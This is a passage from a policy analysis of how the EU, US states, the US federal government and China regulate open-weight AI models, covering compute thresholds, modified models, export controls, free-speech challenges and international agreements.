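| GLM-5 (2026) | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 | 68% |
| Fine-tuning GLM-5 | 40 billion | 1 billion | 2.4 × 10^20 | 0.002% |

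Because training methods have improved, the threshold covers Llama 3.1-405B but not GLM-5, a later and much more capable model. The compute estimate for GLM-5 excludes later training, which also counts towards the threshold, but Z.ai would have had to use almost half as much compute again on that training to reach 10^25.

Kimi K3 is harder to classify because published descriptions give different numbers of active weights. It would cross the EU threshold after training on 16 trillion tokens if Nvidia's figure of 104 billion is right, or after 33 trillion if it has 50 billion active weights. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, 2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25 operations, so at least one Chinese model is probably above the threshold.

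### Responsibility for modified models

Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model using more than a third of the computing power that trained the original becomes the modified model's provider, with duties of their own. For GLM-5, a third is about 2.3 × 10^24 operations, or further training on 9.5 trillion tokens. The billion-token example is almost ten thousand times smaller than that. If the modifier can't find out how much computing power the original took, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25 operations.

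This rule spares thousands of small companies from writing documentation every time they adapt a model. But it leaves out nearly everyone who removes a model's safeguards. Even the longest attempts by O'Brien and colleagues to restore filtered biology knowledge used far less than a third of the computing in the original training. A better rule would also cover modifications that remove safeguards or restore a dangerous ability, however little computing they take. Regulators would then have to find the people responsible, many of whom publish under pseudonyms.

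Other laws still apply. A company that builds a modified model into a product such as a medical device must meet the rules for that product. The EU's new product liability directive, which member states had to put into national law by December 9, 2026, treats software as a product. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and supplies it can be liable as a manufacturer. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so it would cover a company that sells a modified model but probably not a hobbyist who gives one away. An attacker who uses the model to break into a network commits a crime whether or not these product rules apply.

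### Voluntary testing in the United States

On June 2, 2026, the White House issued an executive order asking developers for early access to their models, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reported. According to Reuters' sources, the administration decided in August to exclude open-weight models from its voluntary tests, so CAISI has to examine most of them after publication.

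Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that banning open-weight models would be a terrible idea, but that they should not be exempt from requirements to reduce risk. This is the better position, since testing adds little to the cost of a model near the frontier.

The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, one of two very different bills Congress has considered, advanced in early September. It would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Its sponsor, Representative Gabe Evans, says it addresses economic and national security risks from foreign models. Global Times' *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, an editorial in a Chinese state newspaper, accuses Congress of double standards for warning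 only about foreign models. The criticism has some force, since the removal of safeguards is a problem with open-weight models from any country. Neither account mentions a required safety test, whereas the Manhattan Institute's proposal would make an independent evaluation a condition of release.

The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft from June, would go much further. Companies that train the most powerful models and earn more than $500 million a year would have to publish a safety plan, disclose the results of their risk assessments before each release, and let independent auditors check their compliance every six months. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). For three years, the draft would also stop states from regulating how companies develop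 models. It would not cover a small developer with a dangerous model, and requiring companies to disclose a bad result does not require them to act on it.

### State laws

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure, and puts the heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These larger developers must publish a safety framework and explain how they apply it. Publishing weights counts as deploying a model, and the law has no exemption for open source. New York's RAISE Act, which was amended in 2026 and takes effect on January 1, 2027, now has similar thresholds.

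Both laws therefore cover open-weight developers in principle, but in practice they miss the leading ones. According to ChinaTalk, no released Chinese model had crossed the threshold of 10^26 training operations as of October 20, 2026. A model with GLM-5's design would need more than 400 trillion training tokens to cross it, about 15 times as many as Z.ai used. Meta, Nvidia and Amazon have enough revenue to qualify, but a published model counts as a frontier model only if its own training crossed the compute threshold. California could therefore require a safety framework for a company's closed flagship model and nothing for a smaller open-weight version.

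California's law also doesn't cover people who modify models, unless they use that much computing power themselves. Illinois, or any other state regulating frontier developers, would struggle to enforce an order against a company in Beijing with no staff or assets in the state.

### Export controls before and after publication

Export controls can require a licence before a company sends a technology abroad. In January 2025 the Biden administration applied them to the weights of some closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that the rule excluded published weights, so a developer could avoid the control by publishing them. The exclusion made some sense, because a licence can't keep secret what anyone can download, but it applied no matter how dangerous the model was. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI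 Chips Abroad* (2026), the Trump administration formally rescinded the rule in November 2026 and said the government had never enforced it.

The government has shown that it can act quickly against a closed model. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it turned both models off worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). A similar order could stop an American developer from publishing weights, because publication sends them to every country at once, but it would achieve almost nothing if it came a day after publication. Khawam argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

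Chips are one such chokepoint. Under the November 2026 rule, companies need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that will give Chinese-owned companies access to more than about 750 Nvidia H100s. The Vanguard USA reports that the limit also applies across linked data centres, and that operators already serving such companies have 90 days to get a licence.

If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, 750 chips would need about nine months to train a model like GLM-5 and just over two years to train one that took 2 × 10^25 operations. The same chips could finish the billion-token fine-tuning example in about 13 minutes. Chip controls can therefore delay the next large model, but they do almost nothing to slow new versions of a published one.

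An article in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would destroy open access by forcing developers to check every user, and would do little about domestic misuse. The first objection is strong for ordinary models, but ending open access to an exceptionally dangerous model would be the purpose of the control. The second is correct in both cases, so a government worried about domestic attackers needs a general rule on publication rather than an export rule.

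### Whether publishing weights is free speech

An American rule requiring permission to publish weights would probably face a First Amendment challenge. Courts are especially suspicious of laws that make people get approval before they speak. The closest precedents come from disputes over encryption. In 1999 a federal appeals court panel ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish encryption source code without a licence. The court later withdrew that opinion to hear the case again, but in 2000 another appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code.

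Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights differ from source code because programmers use source code to communicate ideas to each other, while weights mainly serve as instructions for a machine. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) similarly concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. It suggests that a licensing system could borrow from how American regulators approve aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants.

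An essay in Lawfare, a legal publication, makes the opposing case that language models have a claim to be treated as "pure speech" because they are built from human expression and produce more of it. The government would then have to meet the strictest constitutional test, showing that it had a compelling reason for a restriction and had kept it as narrow as possible. Lawfare's reply, *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, points out that a chatbot can express an opinion that neither its user nor anyone at its developer holds. Such an answer is hard to call a message from one person to another. The reply still accepts that some laws on weights could be unconstitutional.

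The reply is more convincing when a company publishes a general assistant, because no customer reads the weights as a statement of ideas. A researcher who publishes weights to demonstrate a scientific finding has a better claim to be communicating something. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers the legal question unsettled and still recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system.

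American legislators could follow *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court decision that required film censors to decide quickly, go to court if they wanted to ban a film, and prove their case to a judge. A law on model weights could apply the same safeguards by setting a fixed deadline and requiring the government to show that a particular model is dangerous. The law would also be easier to defend if it covered only models found dangerous in a worst-case evaluation, because a compute threshold would catch many harmless ones. But a deadline of a few days would leave too little time for the evaluation.

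### China's draft rules

Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that China's government can stop a Chinese company from releasing weights, by legal or other means. He infers that officials didn't consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for more open source and for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster sees an unresolved conflict between those aims. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests could lead to restrictions, but he doubts that fear of dissidents will, because the government already monitors the internet closely.

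Officials had discussed limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai before that speech, as The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported. On October 16 the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to China's export control list. According to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, six would be banned from export and 17 would need a licence. The core technology of a large model, including its weights, would need a licence if the model met any one of three conditions:

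- its training took at least 10^26 operations
- it had at least 2 trillion weights
- it ranked in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety

ChinaTalk reports that only four Chinese models released since mid-2024 had more than 2 trillion weights, including Kimi K3. A rule based on size alone would have missed GLM-5.3, which is smaller than K3 but better at writing exploits. The top-ten condition might cover it, but the draft doesn't specify whose rankings count.

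The ministry's published answers, which ITHome reproduced in full, set out how the rules would treat different ways of supplying a restricted model abroad.

| How a restricted model reaches foreign users | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Through an app or programming interface | Outside the controls |
| Installed on a foreign customer's servers | Needs a licence |
| Installed on the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Can qualify for automatic licensing |
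| Published as open source | Automatic licensing |
| Already public | Outside the controls |

The ministry says companies with automatic licences will essentially be able to export as soon as they file. Filing would give officials a record of each release, and perhaps a chance to intervene, but it isn't a safety test. ChinaTalk points out that exempting technology already in the public domain gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules are final.

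The draft bans on exporting technology for AI-driven malicious code could matter more for safety. They cover technology that meets certain thresholds and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). Separate entries would require a licence to export technology for AI-assisted discovery of software flaws. A general model such as GLM-5.3 can help write malicious code and find flaws, as well as help with ordinary programming. It could still qualify for automatic licensing if officials treated it as a tool for finding flaws, but its developer couldn't legally publish it if they treated it as an attack tool.

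One part of the announcement took effect at once, requiring companies to register exports of the listed technologies until the final rules replace the draft. Within a week, China's state broadcaster said on a social media account it runs that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases, according to ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. Moonshot then published K3.1 Pro's weights in November, although the model has 2.8 trillion parameters. As of November 20, Akin still considered the scope of both the proposed controls and the registration duty unsettled.

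Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have meanwhile reduced the offensive hacking abilities of recent models, and that Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship. The draft may have influenced the companies, but Alibaba also has a commercial reason to keep a paid model closed.

### The jurisdiction problem

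The governments most willing to restrict open weights have the least power over the companies that publish the best ones. The EU's AI Act applies to any developer that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to order a model's withdrawal and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Those powers matter much less to a company that only posts a file online than to one with European customers.

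A developer can also exclude the EU in its licence, as Meta did for companies based there when it released Llama 4. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU, a company that builds the model into a system for the EU market becomes the model's provider. The provider's duties then fall on a company that regulators can reach but that may know little about how the model was trained.

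Altman's worry that the world would build on Chinese open models applies to strict rules as well as voluntary restraint. Another Just Security article argues that shutting down American open-weight development would push the world toward Chinese models without slowing Chinese progress. Hedlin wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority instead. Safer models would help companies looking for a secure one, but an attacker could still choose the most dangerous model available.

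#### Bans and sanctions

A national ban on using Chinese open-weight models could protect companies from hidden backdoors, but it would do little to stop attackers, as Amodei argued in July. It would also disrupt many legitimate users. On August 25, open-weight models handled 54% of the text processed through Vercel's AI Gateway, a service for developers, and Chinese models drove much of the increase in that share, according to Global Times. That figure covers only one company's customers on one day, but it suggests that replacing these models could be expensive.

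Sanctions could have more effect on developers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said they are "on the table", according to a Lawfare article. They could cut a company off from American customers and cloud services. Z.ai, for example, sells its models through Amazon Web Services, as The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) notes. But the American threats mostly concern distillation. If a developer expects sanctions for copying Claude no matter how carefully it tests its own model, it has no extra reason to test. Threatening sanctions for publishing dangerous models without testing them would give developers a reason to test.

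#### Procurement rules

Governments can set conditions on the models they buy without banning others from using models that don't meet them. They could require the results of a worst-case evaluation, signed files, and an account of what the developer removed from the training data. A large public contract might give developers a reason to meet these requirements, and private companies could copy them.

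A government can run a downloaded model without paying its developer, so the developer loses little if the government rejects the model. Procurement rules would put more pressure on cloud companies that sell access to the model and want public contracts. Those companies could refuse to host a new model until its developer supplied the required evidence. The rules could improve the documentation of widely used models, but they wouldn't stop a developer from releasing a model if it was willing to forgo those sales.

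#### International agreement

An agreement between the United States and China could cover most of the leading open-weight developers. The US government would need a law or order that could withstand a free-speech challenge, while the Chinese government already has the power to stop a release. Both have reason to negotiate because attackers can use a published model against targets in any country, including the developer's own. China's commerce ministry has proposed international talks on the spread of AI and the loss of control over it.

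The agreement could start with serious biological and hacking abilities. Each government would make its developers test for these before publishing a model's weights, and would block the release if the model exceeded an agreed level. The two sides would have to share some test methods, but not training secrets or models. They would also need to include France, where Mistral is based, and any other country whose developers came close to the frontier.

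Part of such an agreement is easy to check, because both sides can download a published model and test it. But by then a violation can't be undone, and neither side can easily confirm what tests the other ran before publication. The agreement would work better if each government notified the other of a major release and shared its test results a few weeks in advance. China's registration system already requires companies to file before they publish, so Beijing could add a safety test to it without creating a new procedure.
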